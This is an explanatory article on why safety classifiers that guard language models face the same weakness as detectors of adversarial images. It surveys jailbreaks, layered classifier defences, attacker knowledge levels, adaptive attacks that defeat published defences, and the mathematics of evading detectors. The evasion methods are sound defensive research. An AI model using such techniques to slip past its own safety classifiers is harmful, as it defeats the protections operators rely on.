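# Why safety classifiers for language models face the same problem as detectors of adversarial images

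## Adversarial examples, guarded models and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker chooses to make a learned model give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term for pictures that looked unchanged to a person but that a neural network misclassified. Other researchers then built detectors to recognise adversarial inputs so that a system could reject them, and Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten of these. Companies that offer language models now use a similar component called a safety classifier, a separate model that labels the language model's input or output as allowed or harmful. It is still an open question how far the failure of the image detectors carries over to safety classifiers.

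### A new label for the same picture

The best-known adversarial example, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), is a photograph of a panda with an added pattern too faint for a viewer to notice. The pattern changed the image classifier GoogLeNet's label from "panda" to "gibbon". The classifier's confidence rose from 57.7% for "panda" to 99.3% for "gibbon", according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the picture. No pixel value changed by more than 0.007 on the network's scale, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

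Let $x$ be a natural image, one made without hostile intent, and let $C(x)=l$ be the label the classifier gives it. An image $x'$ is an adversarial example if it lies close to $x$ and $C(x') \neq l$. A targeted attack is stricter, because the attacker picks a label $t$ beforehand and needs $C(x')=t$. Szegedy's team ran targeted attacks on the network AlexNet and got it to label a set of different pictures "ostrich".

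"Close" needs a measure, and two are common:

$$\|x'-x\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2} \qquad\qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i |x'_i-x_i|$$

The $L_2$ distance between two images is the straight-line distance, with each pixel as one coordinate, and the $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. A 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, here with values between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 gives an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.01 and an $L_2$ distance of 0.28. Changing only one pixel, by 0.28, gives the same $L_2$ distance but an $L_\infty$ distance 28 times as large. A claim that a model withstands "small" changes therefore means little unless it specifies the distance measure and the limit.

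Attackers find $x'$ by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains the network. In training, the procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction in which a slight change makes the wanted label more likely, and how strongly. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes each step as a little push: find the direction in which a picture of an airplane becomes more probably a "cat", and move the picture that way. Szegedy and colleagues wrote the task, for a change $r$ and a target label $t$, as

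$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+r)=t, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

where $m$ is the number of pixel values and the last condition keeps them within the legal range. The exact problem is hard, so they searched for a change that made $c|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,t)$ small, with the constant $c$ balancing the size of the change against the success of the relabelling. Goodfellow's team found a shortcut that takes a single step:

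$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the training loss, $\theta$ the weights and $y$ the true label. Every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. On handwritten digits, a change of $\epsilon = 0.25$ is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. This one step gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose score is the weighted sum $w^\top x$, to explain why such small changes suffice. If the attacker moves each of $n$ pixels by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is now the average size of a weight. The shift grows with $n$ while the limit per pixel stays at $\epsilon$, so a picture with a hundred times as many pixels allows a hundred times the shift. Neural networks are not linear, but on this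 account they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

Random noise harms a classifier much less than adversarial changes do, because its effects mostly cancel out. Szegedy's team added so much noise to images of digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Good results on ordinary or noisy inputs are therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will perform on inputs that an attacker has searched for.

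An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even when the two have different designs and different training data. The strength of this effect, called transfer, varies considerably. In the 2013 experiments, examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while examples made for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Larger random noise caused no errors in either. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) links transfer to changes that align with the models' weights, which fits the linear account. An attacker who cannot attack a model directly can use transfer by building a substitute, making adversarial examples for it, and trying them on the original.

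### From pictures to prompts

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give an answer that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, defines jailbreaks by their purpose of getting around restrictions on a model's outputs. The definition does not require the input to be close to a natural one, so jailbreaks at first seem different from adversarial images.

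The wider definition of an adversarial example covers both altered images and jailbreaks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes any input designed to force an erroneous output, and gives malware as a case where the change need not be small. A malware author can rewrite a program freely as long as it still does its damage and the classifier labels it benign. Similarly, someone attempting a jailbreak can write anything as long as a harmful answer comes back.

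A universal jailbreak is one attack that works for many different harmful requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) treat universal jailbreaks as the main danger where chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are concerned. They reason that a non-expert would need reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of a long process, and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one.

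### One request through a guarded system

Training a model to refuse does not stop every jailbreak, so operators put classifiers around it. The language model is then the guarded model, and together with its classifiers it forms the guarded system. Sharma's team at Anthropic, an AI company, built a guarded system with two classifiers. Suppose a user asks this system for help purifying a restricted chemical, a request that the team's rules list as harmful.

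The request goes first to the input classifier, which computes a score from the user's text alone. If the score is high, the system blocks the request before it reaches the guarded model. If the user has reworded the request and the score stays low, the guarded model receives it but may still refuse. If the model begins to answer, the output classifier computes a new score after every token (a word or a piece of one) to estimate whether the whole answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer once that score passes a set limit. To succeed, the user needs joint evasion, meaning one input that passes every classifier and still gets the harmful result from the guarded model.

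Even good classifiers can fail because of careless mistakes in the code around them. During Anthropic's tests of an early version, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

The output classifier in this design judges the answer without the question, so it may miss an answer written in a private code that the user set up in the prompt. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up such codes. Other developers use an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example in which the same classifier passes a prompt on its own but flags it once the answer is attached. Llama Guard, a classifier built from the Llama language model, can judge either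 a prompt alone or a prompt with its answer.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A safety classifier usually outputs a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system acts. The scores in this table are invented.

| Text | Actual kind | Score | Flagged at 0.3 | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to purify a restricted chemical | harmful | 0.97 | yes | yes | yes |
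| Request to scale up its production | harmful | 0.88 | yes | yes | yes |
| Request for ways to acquire it | harmful | 0.74 | yes | yes | no |
| The purification request, disguised | harmful | 0.41 | yes | no | no |
| Novelist's question about a fictional poisoning | harmless | 0.62 | yes | yes | no |
| Question about a household cleaner | harmless | 0.35 | yes | no | no |
| High-school chemistry question | harmless | 0.12 | no | no | no |
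| Question about a common medicine | harmless | 0.08 | no | no | no |
| Bread recipe | harmless | 0.02 | no | no | no |

With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags three of the four harmful texts, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the five harmless texts, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 stops it from flagging the novelist's text but lowers the true positive rate to 50%. At 0.3, it flags all four harmful texts, but two of the five harmless users get a refusal. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

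The operator chooses which point on the curve to use. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an input classifier with openly available weights and leaves the threshold to whoever deploys it, because a consumer chatbot and a research tool may need different limits on the same scores. False positives matter a great deal in practice. Sharma's team reports that an improved version of its classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests.

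The disguised request in the table is an adversarial example against the classifier: it keeps the original goal but lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.41. A true positive rate is an average over a fixed collection of texts, and an attacker has no reason to draw from that collection. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but those odds don't apply to an attacker who searches for one using a gradient or repeated attempts.

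### Three attackers

How well the search goes depends on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner tested image detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge, and each kind of attacker has a counterpart among users of language models.

An attacker with zero knowledge does not know the detector exists and attacks only the image classifier. The equivalent for a language model is a user who pastes in a jailbreak from an internet forum without knowing that the operator has installed a filter.

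An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. Anyone who has read the *Constitutional Classifiers* paper is roughly in this position for the system it describes, because Sharma's team published the overall method and the rules but withheld some details for security. Such a reader could train a substitute classifier using a similar method and hope that attacks that fool the substitute also fool the original.

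An attacker with perfect knowledge knows the detector's parameters. Anyone who downloads the weights of *HaloGuard 1.0* can compute its score and gradients for any prompt, in private and as often as they like.

A guarded system has several parts, and an attacker may know some better than others, so categories of attacker knowledge fit it imperfectly. For example, an operator could place an open classifier in front of a closed language model. The attacker would then have perfect knowledge of the classifier, apart from its threshold, but could only send requests to the model behind it. NIST calls the many cases between full knowledge and almost none "gray-box" attacks. Anyone making a claim about a safety classifier should specify the attacker's access to each component.

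Security researchers assume that the attacker knows the design. The rule goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a cipher should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Researchers make this assumption because designs leak, and the makers of a filter often publish them. They also make it because a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker will withstand attackers who know less, while the reverse does not hold.

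The rule permits secrets, but Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for a good one. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by sending queries. An encryption key meets both conditions. The weights of a closed safety classifier seem to meet them much less well, because replacing the weights means training again and every blocked or answered request reveals something about where the classifier's boundary lies. Keeping the weights private may slow an attacker down, but it is a weak basis for a security claim.

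What an attacker knows matters only if the attacker uses it. A static attack, such as a list of old jailbreaks, is fixed in advance without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against that particular defence. Static tests are popular because they are easy to run and give the same result each time, but they measure little more than whether a defence stops old attacks. Carlini and Wagner had included the zero-knowledge attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against that attacker. Two years later they regretted not having said so, and asked others to stop citing their paper in support of such tests.

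Designers of defences for language models have kept the habit of testing against static attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences. In the designers' own tests, most of these had shown attack success rates (the share of harmful goals that the attacker achieves) near zero. With adaptive attacks, the rate rose above 90% for most of the 12. Two of the defences mark or repeat the trusted parts of a prompt, and for these a static test gave rates as low as 1%, compared with more than 95% for an adaptive search. The team used a great deal of computing power and asked whether each defence could be broken, leaving aside how much time and money an attack would take. An operator who mainly wants to make misuse slow and expensive would need to know that as well.

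Sharma's team compares its layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice lies over a solid part of the next. The comparison suits static attacks well, but an adaptive attacker looks for a place where the holes line up. Every layer in the system is a learned model, including the classifiers, which are fine-tuned language models. It is therefore unclear whether adding a classifier removes the guarded model's weakness or adds a second model with the same weakness.

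## How ten detectors of adversarial images failed in 2017

Researchers first tried to make networks label adversarial images correctly. By 2017 they had proposed many such defences, and according to Carlini and Wagner none worked. Several groups then turned to detectors, which only have to flag altered images rather than label them correctly. That looked easier, although theorists have since questioned how much easier it is.

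Detection assumes that adversarial images from all attacks share some property that natural images lack. Carlini and Wagner tested this assumption on ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector could evade all ten, though one made the attack considerably harder.

### Four ideas for a detector

Three of the detectors use a second neural network, or an extra output of the original one, to recognise adversarial images. Three use principal component analysis, which replaces the pixel values with coordinates called components. Natural images vary most along the first components and hardly at all along the last. Two detectors compare distributions of images, one randomises the network, and one blurs the image.

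| Idea | Designers | How the design works |
|---|---|---|
| Second network | Grosse and colleagues | The classifier has an extra class for adversarial images |
| Second network | Gong and colleagues | A separate network labels each image natural or adversarial |
| Second network | Metzen and colleagues | A separate network takes the classifier's inner layers as its input |
| Principal components | Hendrycks and Gimpel | A test measures how much an image uses the last components |
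| Principal components | Bhagoji and colleagues | The classifier receives only the first components |
| Principal components | Li and Li | A chain of simple classifiers examines the components of the inner layers |
| Distribution test | Grosse and colleagues | A statistical test compares a whole set of images with a natural set |
| Distribution test | Feinman and colleagues | A score measures how near an image lies to training images with the same label |
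| Randomising | Feinman and colleagues | The network runs many times with random parts switched off |
| Blurring | Li and Li | A filter blurs the image before the network classifies it |

Blurring the image and reducing the number of its components change the classifier's input in the hope that the attack will no longer work, so strictly speaking neither method is a detector.

Carlini and Wagner used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. Their undefended networks correctly classified 99.4% of natural images from MNIST and 91.5% from CIFAR-10. They measured each defence by distortion, the mean $L_2$ distance between the original images and the adversarial examples they found. A useful detector should either stop the attack or force the attacker to change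 the image so much that a person would notice. On MNIST, the usual baseline without a detector was a distortion of 2.05.

### One loss for the classifier and the detector

All their tailored attacks build on a method that the two had already described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). For a target label $t$, the attacker uses gradient descent to solve

$$\text{minimise } \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x')$$

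$$\ell(x')=\max\big(\max\{Z(x')_i : i\neq t\}-Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big)$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the logit for class $i$, the network's raw score before softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The loss compares the target class's logit with the highest logit among the other classes. If the target's logit is 4 and the highest other logit is 6, the loss is 2, and the attack changes the pixels to reduce it. With $\kappa=0$, the loss stays at zero once the target's logit is the highest, so the attack then only has to bring the picture closer to the original. With a larger $\kappa$, the target's logit has to lead by more, which produces high-confidence adversarial examples that transfer better to other networks.

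As in the formula of Szegedy's team, $c$ balances the two terms. The attacker finds a good value by binary search, because a value that is too small leaves the label unchanged and one that is too large changes the picture more than necessary. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, the attacker in the 2016 version writes the picture as $x'=\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)$ and searches over $w$, which can take any value.

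Using logits instead of probabilities makes a large practical difference. When one class leads its only rival by 10 in logits, the rival's probability is about 0.00005, and small changes to the pixels hardly affect it. Probabilities can also vary by several orders of magnitude during an attack, so no single value of $c$ works for the whole search, whereas logits usually vary by about one order of magnitude.

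A separate detector $D$ adds a second requirement. Let $Z_F$ be the logits of the classifier and $Z_D$ the logit of the detector, which is positive when the detector flags the image. Carlini and Wagner combined the two into one function $G$ with $N+1$ classes. The first $N$ keep the logits that the classifier gave them. The last class means "detected", and its value is the largest class logit, scaled up or down by the detector:

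$$G_{N+1}(x)=\big(1+Z_D(x)\big)\,\max_{1\le k\le N} Z_{F,k}(x)$$

In one example, an attacker wants a two-class classifier to label an image from class 1 as class 2. The class logits are 3 and 5, so the classifier already gives the wrong label. If $Z_D=0.4$, the extra class gets $(0.4+1)\times 5=7$, the highest of the three values, so the combined system detects the image. The loss is $7-5=2$, and the attack continues. Near this point the loss equals $Z_D$ times the class-2 logit, so a small change in $Z_D$ changes the loss by five times as much, and gradient descent mainly lowers $Z_D$. If the attack brings $Z_D$ down to $-0.4$, the extra class gets $0.6\times 5=3$. The highest value is now 5, and the image passes as class 2.

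The construction works only if the largest class logit is positive. If it is negative, flagging an image lowers its "detected" score instead of raising it.

The attacker can now replace $Z$ with $G$ and run the old attack otherwise unchanged. Any example that reaches an ordinary target class has fooled the classifier and passed the detector. $G$ is close to linear in the logits, so the search for a good $c$ still works.

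### Detectors that were neural networks

Grosse and colleagues proposed the extra class in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017). They trained an ordinary classifier, made adversarial examples against it, and trained a new classifier to put them all in an "outlier" class, regardless of which attack produced them. In Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge test, the new classifier flagged 98.5% of adversarial digits and correctly labeled half of the rest. Gong's separate network flagged 98%.

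When the attacker had perfect knowledge of the defence, every attack on Grosse's retrained classifier succeeded, and the mean distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Every attack on Gong's detector, using $G$, also succeeded, at a distortion of 2.31. Both networks had been trained to recognise attacks on the original classifier, and the attacker searched again with the detector included. Neither design had been claimed to work on CIFAR, where catching 70% of adversarial examples meant rejecting 40% of natural photographs, and attacking the defended system took less than 5% more distortion.

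Metzen's detector uses the classifier's inner layers, which hold more abstract features than the pixels do. It detected 99% of examples from two weak attacks, including the single-step method of Goodfellow's team. Against the stronger attack, with the attacker still unaware of the detector, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train had a true positive rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 28%. They found this detector very hard to train, so the original may have done somewhat better. The joint attack defeated the detector completely. It increased distortion by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but a viewer could not tell the altered photographs from the originals.

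To imitate an attacker with limited knowledge, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half. The defender trained a network with Grosse's extra class on one half, and the attacker trained a substitute of the same design on the other. Examples made to fool the substitute also fooled the defender's network 98% of the time, with a mean distortion of 5.3. Without the detector, the success rate was also 98%, with a mean distortion of 5.1. Not knowing the parameters more than doubled the distortion the attacker needed, but the detector itself added only 4%. Against Metzen's design, ordinary examples transferred 84% of the time. High-confidence examples transferred 98% of the time but needed 28% more distortion.

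### Differences that were not about attacks

Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that adversarial digits use the last principal components far more than natural digits do. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the result and traced it to the border of the MNIST images. The makers of MNIST centred each digit on a larger blank grid, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 components are concentrated on these pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training images. An ordinary attack leaves faint grey values at the border, and the detector was detecting these values. The difference disappeared on CIFAR photographs, which have no blank border. On MNIST, an attacker could evade the detector by changing only the earlier components.

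Bhagoji's design forces the attacker to alter the components it keeps, because the classifier receives nothing else. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions that kept between 9 and 784 components. Fooling the version with 25 took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the version with all 784. But these were simple fully connected networks, and an ordinary convolutional network, the standard design for images, was more accurate and harder to attack even with no defence. When they fed the reduced images to a convolutional network, the reduction gave no extra protection.

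Li and Li's chain of classifiers accepts an image only if every stage accepts it. In their own test, which used an older attack, the first stage detected 80% of adversarial examples with no false positives. Against the stronger attack on MNIST, it detected 62% and wrongly flagged 37% of natural images. Each further stage wrongly rejects more natural images, and the full chain rejected 92% of natural digits and 98% of natural photographs.

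The distribution tests have more theory behind them. Grosse's team assumed that the defender has a whole set of images that are either all natural or all adversarial, which is a much easier task than judging one picture. The exact test can detect any difference between two distributions, but it takes too long to compute, so they used an approximation. The approximation could not distinguish 100 adversarial digits or 10,000 adversarial CIFAR images from natural ones.

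Feinman's team gave each image a score, called its kernel density, by comparing the network's last hidden layer for that image with the same layer for training images of the predicted class. Unusual images should score low. On CIFAR, 80% of adversarial examples scored as more typical than the images they were made from. The score did work on MNIST when the attacker didn't know about the detector. To get past it, Carlini and Wagner added a second loss that penalised any image less typical than the median training image. They first fooled the classifier, then adjusted the result until the detector accepted it. Mean distortion rose to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice something wrong with the digit.

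Blurring removed 80% of low-confidence adversarial digits when the attacker did not know about it. But blurring only averages neighbouring pixels, which a network's layers already do, so an attacker who knows about the blur can treat it as one more layer at the start of the network. An attack that did this needed no additional distortion.

### The dropout detector

Dropout switches off a random part of a network's units, and developers normally use it only during training. Feinman and colleagues left it on afterwards and ran the network $L$ times on the same image. They expected a natural image to get nearly the same answer each time and an adversarial one to get varying answers. With $F_r(x)$ as the list of class probabilities from one randomised run, they defined the uncertainty as

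$$U(x)=\frac1L\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|_2^2-\left\|\frac1L\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\right\|_2^2$$

If all the runs agree, $U$ is zero. If half of them give the probabilities $(1,0)$ and half give $(0,1)$, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.5, so $U=0.5$. The detector flags an image when $U$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. With 30 runs and $\tau=0.02$, it caught 96% of weak attacks on MNIST and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of natural digits. In the zero-knowledge setting, it also caught 75% of the stronger attack's examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR.

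For the perfect-knowledge attack, Carlini and Wagner first tried the method that had beaten Gong's and Metzen's detectors, replacing $Z_D(x)$ with $U(x)-\tau$. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting examples. An evaluator who stopped here could have truthfully reported that the detector caught most examples from an adaptive attacker who fully knew its design.

The fault lay in the loss. The formula for $U$ uses probabilities, so the combined function varied too widely for any choice of $c$, and gradient descent seldom found a good example. The pair gave up on the combined function and asked what kind of image would have low uncertainty. If nearly every randomised network gives the label $t$ to an image, its uncertainty will be low without any term for $U$ in the loss. They therefore drew $K$ random dropout patterns, which gave them $K$ fixed networks with logits $Z_1,\dots,Z_K$, and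 attacked all of these together:

$$\ell'(x')=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The detector, the attacker's knowledge and the underlying attack method were the same as before, and only the loss had changed. An attack can fail because no adversarial example is within reach or because the search missed one, and the failure rate alone doesn't show which.

The detector did force attackers to distort images more. On MNIST the mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the level that people notice. On CIFAR it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, though viewers still could not see the change. Carlini and Wagner conceded that this was the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and they thought randomisation the most promising direction for further work. They explain that an attacker who cannot predict the dropout pattern needs an example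 that works on many networks, which is much like fooling a network with unknown parameters. Transferable examples on CIFAR need about four times the distortion of ordinary ones. The detector therefore removed much of the advantage of perfect knowledge, but it did not stop an attacker with less knowledge. Examples made for one digit network fooled another, trained on different data, 90% of the time, and 98% with 15% more distortion.

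### How to test a detector

Carlini and Wagner ended with advice that they admitted might seem obvious, though most of the papers they examined had followed none of it. They advised designers to test detectors against the strongest known iterative attacks, because results against single-step attacks had repeatedly been misleading. Designers should then write a differentiable function that is low when an image both fools the classifier and passes as natural, and attack the detector by minimizing that function.

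Carlini and Wagner also asked for true and false positive rates instead of a single accuracy figure, because a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful if it never rejects a natural image, but worthless if most of its errors are false alarms. They wanted designers to report at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. They warned against testing on MNIST alone, since kernel density had been among the strongest detectors on MNIST but was useless on CIFAR. Finally, they asked designers to publish their code. Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, even after requests, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them, and there is some doubt about how closely the copies matched the originals.

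Designers did start to test their defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the share of defence papers with such tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They also weakened or broke all 13 of the recent defences they examined, most of which had passed an adaptive test by their own designers.

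### Several weak detectors together

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combinations of imperfect detectors to see whether each detector would catch what the others missed. The best known combination, feature squeezing, compares the classifier's output on the original image with its output on two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one with smoothed pixels. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few, so the two should complement each other. Its designers had reported over 99% accuracy on a mix of natural images and adversarial images from static attacks.

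An adaptive attack on the combination succeeded on every image tried. On MNIST, the attack needed a distortion of 4.76, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone and 1.38 for no defence. On CIFAR, the combination was easier to beat than colour reduction alone, requiring a distortion of 0.60 rather than 0.95.

He and colleagues also joined the detectors of Gong and Metzen with Feinman's kernel density detector, and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. The attack needed only one change to the function $G$. The detector's logit becomes the largest of the three,

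$$D(x)=\max_j D_j(x)$$

so that driving $D$ below zero gets the image past all of them. Distortion on CIFAR went from 0.11 without any detector to 0.18 with all three, and the changes remained invisible.

They attributed this to transfer, because examples made to fool one detector often fooled the others. Examples made for Metzen's detector fooled Gong's 51% of the time and the kernel density detector 92% of the time, but examples made for kernel density fooled the other two only about a fifth of the time. Since kernel density had already failed on CIFAR, it probably added little to the combination. The joint attack did not depend on transfer, though, because it searched for examples that fooled all three detectors at once.

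### Attacks that fail for their own reasons

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found failures similar to the dropout case. Seven of the defences seemed strong only because they left the attacker without a useful gradient, for example by rounding pixel values or adding randomness. The team got past six of these completely and one in part by approximating the gradient or averaging over the randomness.

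One of the seven was a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an image's neighbours are spread around it inside the network. Its designers, who did not intend it as a full defence, had attacked it with a joint loss much like the ones above and reported that the attack had a 0% success rate. Athalye and colleagues took this as a sign that the attack's search was failing, because an attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed. The measure depends on an image's nearest neighbours, which change as the attack alters the image, so the gradient kept pointing in the wrong direction.

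The attack that worked used high-confidence adversarial examples made against the classifier alone. They reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of them as natural, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

Athalye and colleagues list other signs that an attack is flawed. A single-step attack may do better than one with many steps, or an attack without gradients better than one that uses them. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that the gradient search missed. Allowing more distortion may fail to raise the success rate. These checks can expose a bad test, but passing them does not prove that a defence is sound.

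Tramèr and colleagues found faulty losses in the designers' own adaptive tests. One detector adds noise to an image and checks whether the logits shift more than they would for a natural image. Attacks that aim for high confidence give themselves away because the classifier is too sure, and attacks that aim for the smallest change give themselves away because noise easily undoes them. The team instead chose a natural image $x_t$ from another class and searched for an altered image with the same logits:

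$$\text{minimise } \|Z(x')-Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

An image whose logits resemble those of a natural picture also has a natural level of confidence. The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71%. This attack reduced it to 17%, and to zero when the team also averaged over the noise. The classifier gave the wrong label every time.

Another detector requires an image to be stable under noise and also close to a class boundary. Its designers had tested it with an attack that tried to minimise a sum of four losses, which is very hard. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial example and moved it in a straight line towards the original image, using binary search to find a point that passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, classification accuracy fell to 0% and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images. The team concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing, because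 for any fixed attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

### Meeting two constraints at once

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why joint attacks so often fail. The usual approach minimises a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L}(f,x',t)+\lambda\, g(x')$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss and $g(x')$ is negative when the detector accepts the image. Nobody knows the right weight $\lambda$ in advance, and the best value may change during the search. With a poor weight, the attack may push $g$ far below zero while the classifier still gives the correct label. The team calls this perturbation waste, because the attacker has spent a limited allowance of change on a constraint that the image already met.

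Their simpler remedy works on one constraint at a time. While the classifier still resists, each step reduces $\mathcal{L}$. Once it gives the target label, the steps reduce $g$, and the attack switches back if the label is lost. The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, though, and then each step undoes part of the last one. A second version removes from each step the part that would disturb the other constraint. When working on the classifier, it follows

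$$u=\nabla\mathcal{L}-\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g$$

which is at right angles to $\nabla g$. Take an image with two pixels, $\nabla\mathcal{L}=(2,1)$ and $\nabla g=(-1,0)$. A plain step against $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ lowers the first pixel and so raises the detector's score. The formula gives $u=(0,1)$, so the attack changes only the second pixel, which improves the classifier's loss and, for a small step, leaves the detector's score where it was.

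Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. They ran both versions of their attack on three of them but only the second on the steganalysis detector, which can process just one image per second. The table gives the attack's highest success rate against each detector when no pixel changes by more than 0.01.

| Detector | Attack success reported by its designers | Success at a 5% false positive rate | Success at a 50% false positive rate |
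|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot, which plants weak spots to lure attackers | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense Layer Analysis, a second network on inner layers | at most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, which compares two classifiers | at most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Steganalysis, which looks for traces between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 54% |

With a limit of about 0.03 per pixel, the attack always succeeded against all four detectors at a 5% false positive rate. The last column describes a detector that rejects half of all natural images. No operator would accept that rate, and the attack still often worked. For the steganalysis detector, the team replaced part of the original design with a small neural network, so that result is less direct than the others. They also warned against using their method as a standard test without first studying the defence.

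The most robust detectors had been trained against attacks on themselves. One design has a separate detector for each class, and its designers trained these on images altered specifically to deceive them. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. But the designers had tested it with an attack that was weaker than necessary, because it tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors when it needed to raise only one. With a better loss, and at a 5% false positive rate, the team lowered accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for another. Running the attack for longer, with more restarts, lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, so 37% may be close to the true figure. That is still less than a single classifier achieves when it is trained to label adversarial images correctly, the task that detection was supposed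 to avoid. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) continues in this direction, with a training method in which the attacker keeps searching for images that pass the detector while the defender keeps adjusting the detector to catch them.

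## Why detection is about as hard as correct classification

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial images is only slightly easier than labelling them correctly. Anyone who has a detector that withstands changes up to a distance $\epsilon$ can use it to build a classifier that labels images correctly under changes up to $\epsilon/2$. This classifier may need too much computing time to be practical, but researchers can use the proof to translate any claim about a detector into a claim about a classifier, and they are much better at judging whether claims about classifiers are believable.

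### Risk with and without a reject option

In the theorem, "detector" means the classifier together with whatever flags the images. This system $f$ either gives an image $x$ one of the ordinary labels or rejects it, written $f(x)=\bot$. An ordinary classifier must always give a label.

The risk of either system is the share of natural images that it fails to label correctly. For a random natural image $x$ with true label $y$,

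$$R(f)=\Pr\big[f(x)\neq y\big]$$

Rejecting a natural image counts as a failure. The robust risk of a classifier is the share of images for which an attacker can find a wrongly labelled image $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f)=\Pr\big[\text{some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\epsilon \text{ has } f(x')\neq y\big]$$

With a reject option, rejecting $x'$ is as good as labelling it correctly, but the system must still label $x$ itself:

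$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f)=\Pr\big[f(x)\neq y,\ \text{or some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\epsilon \text{ has } f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}\big]$$

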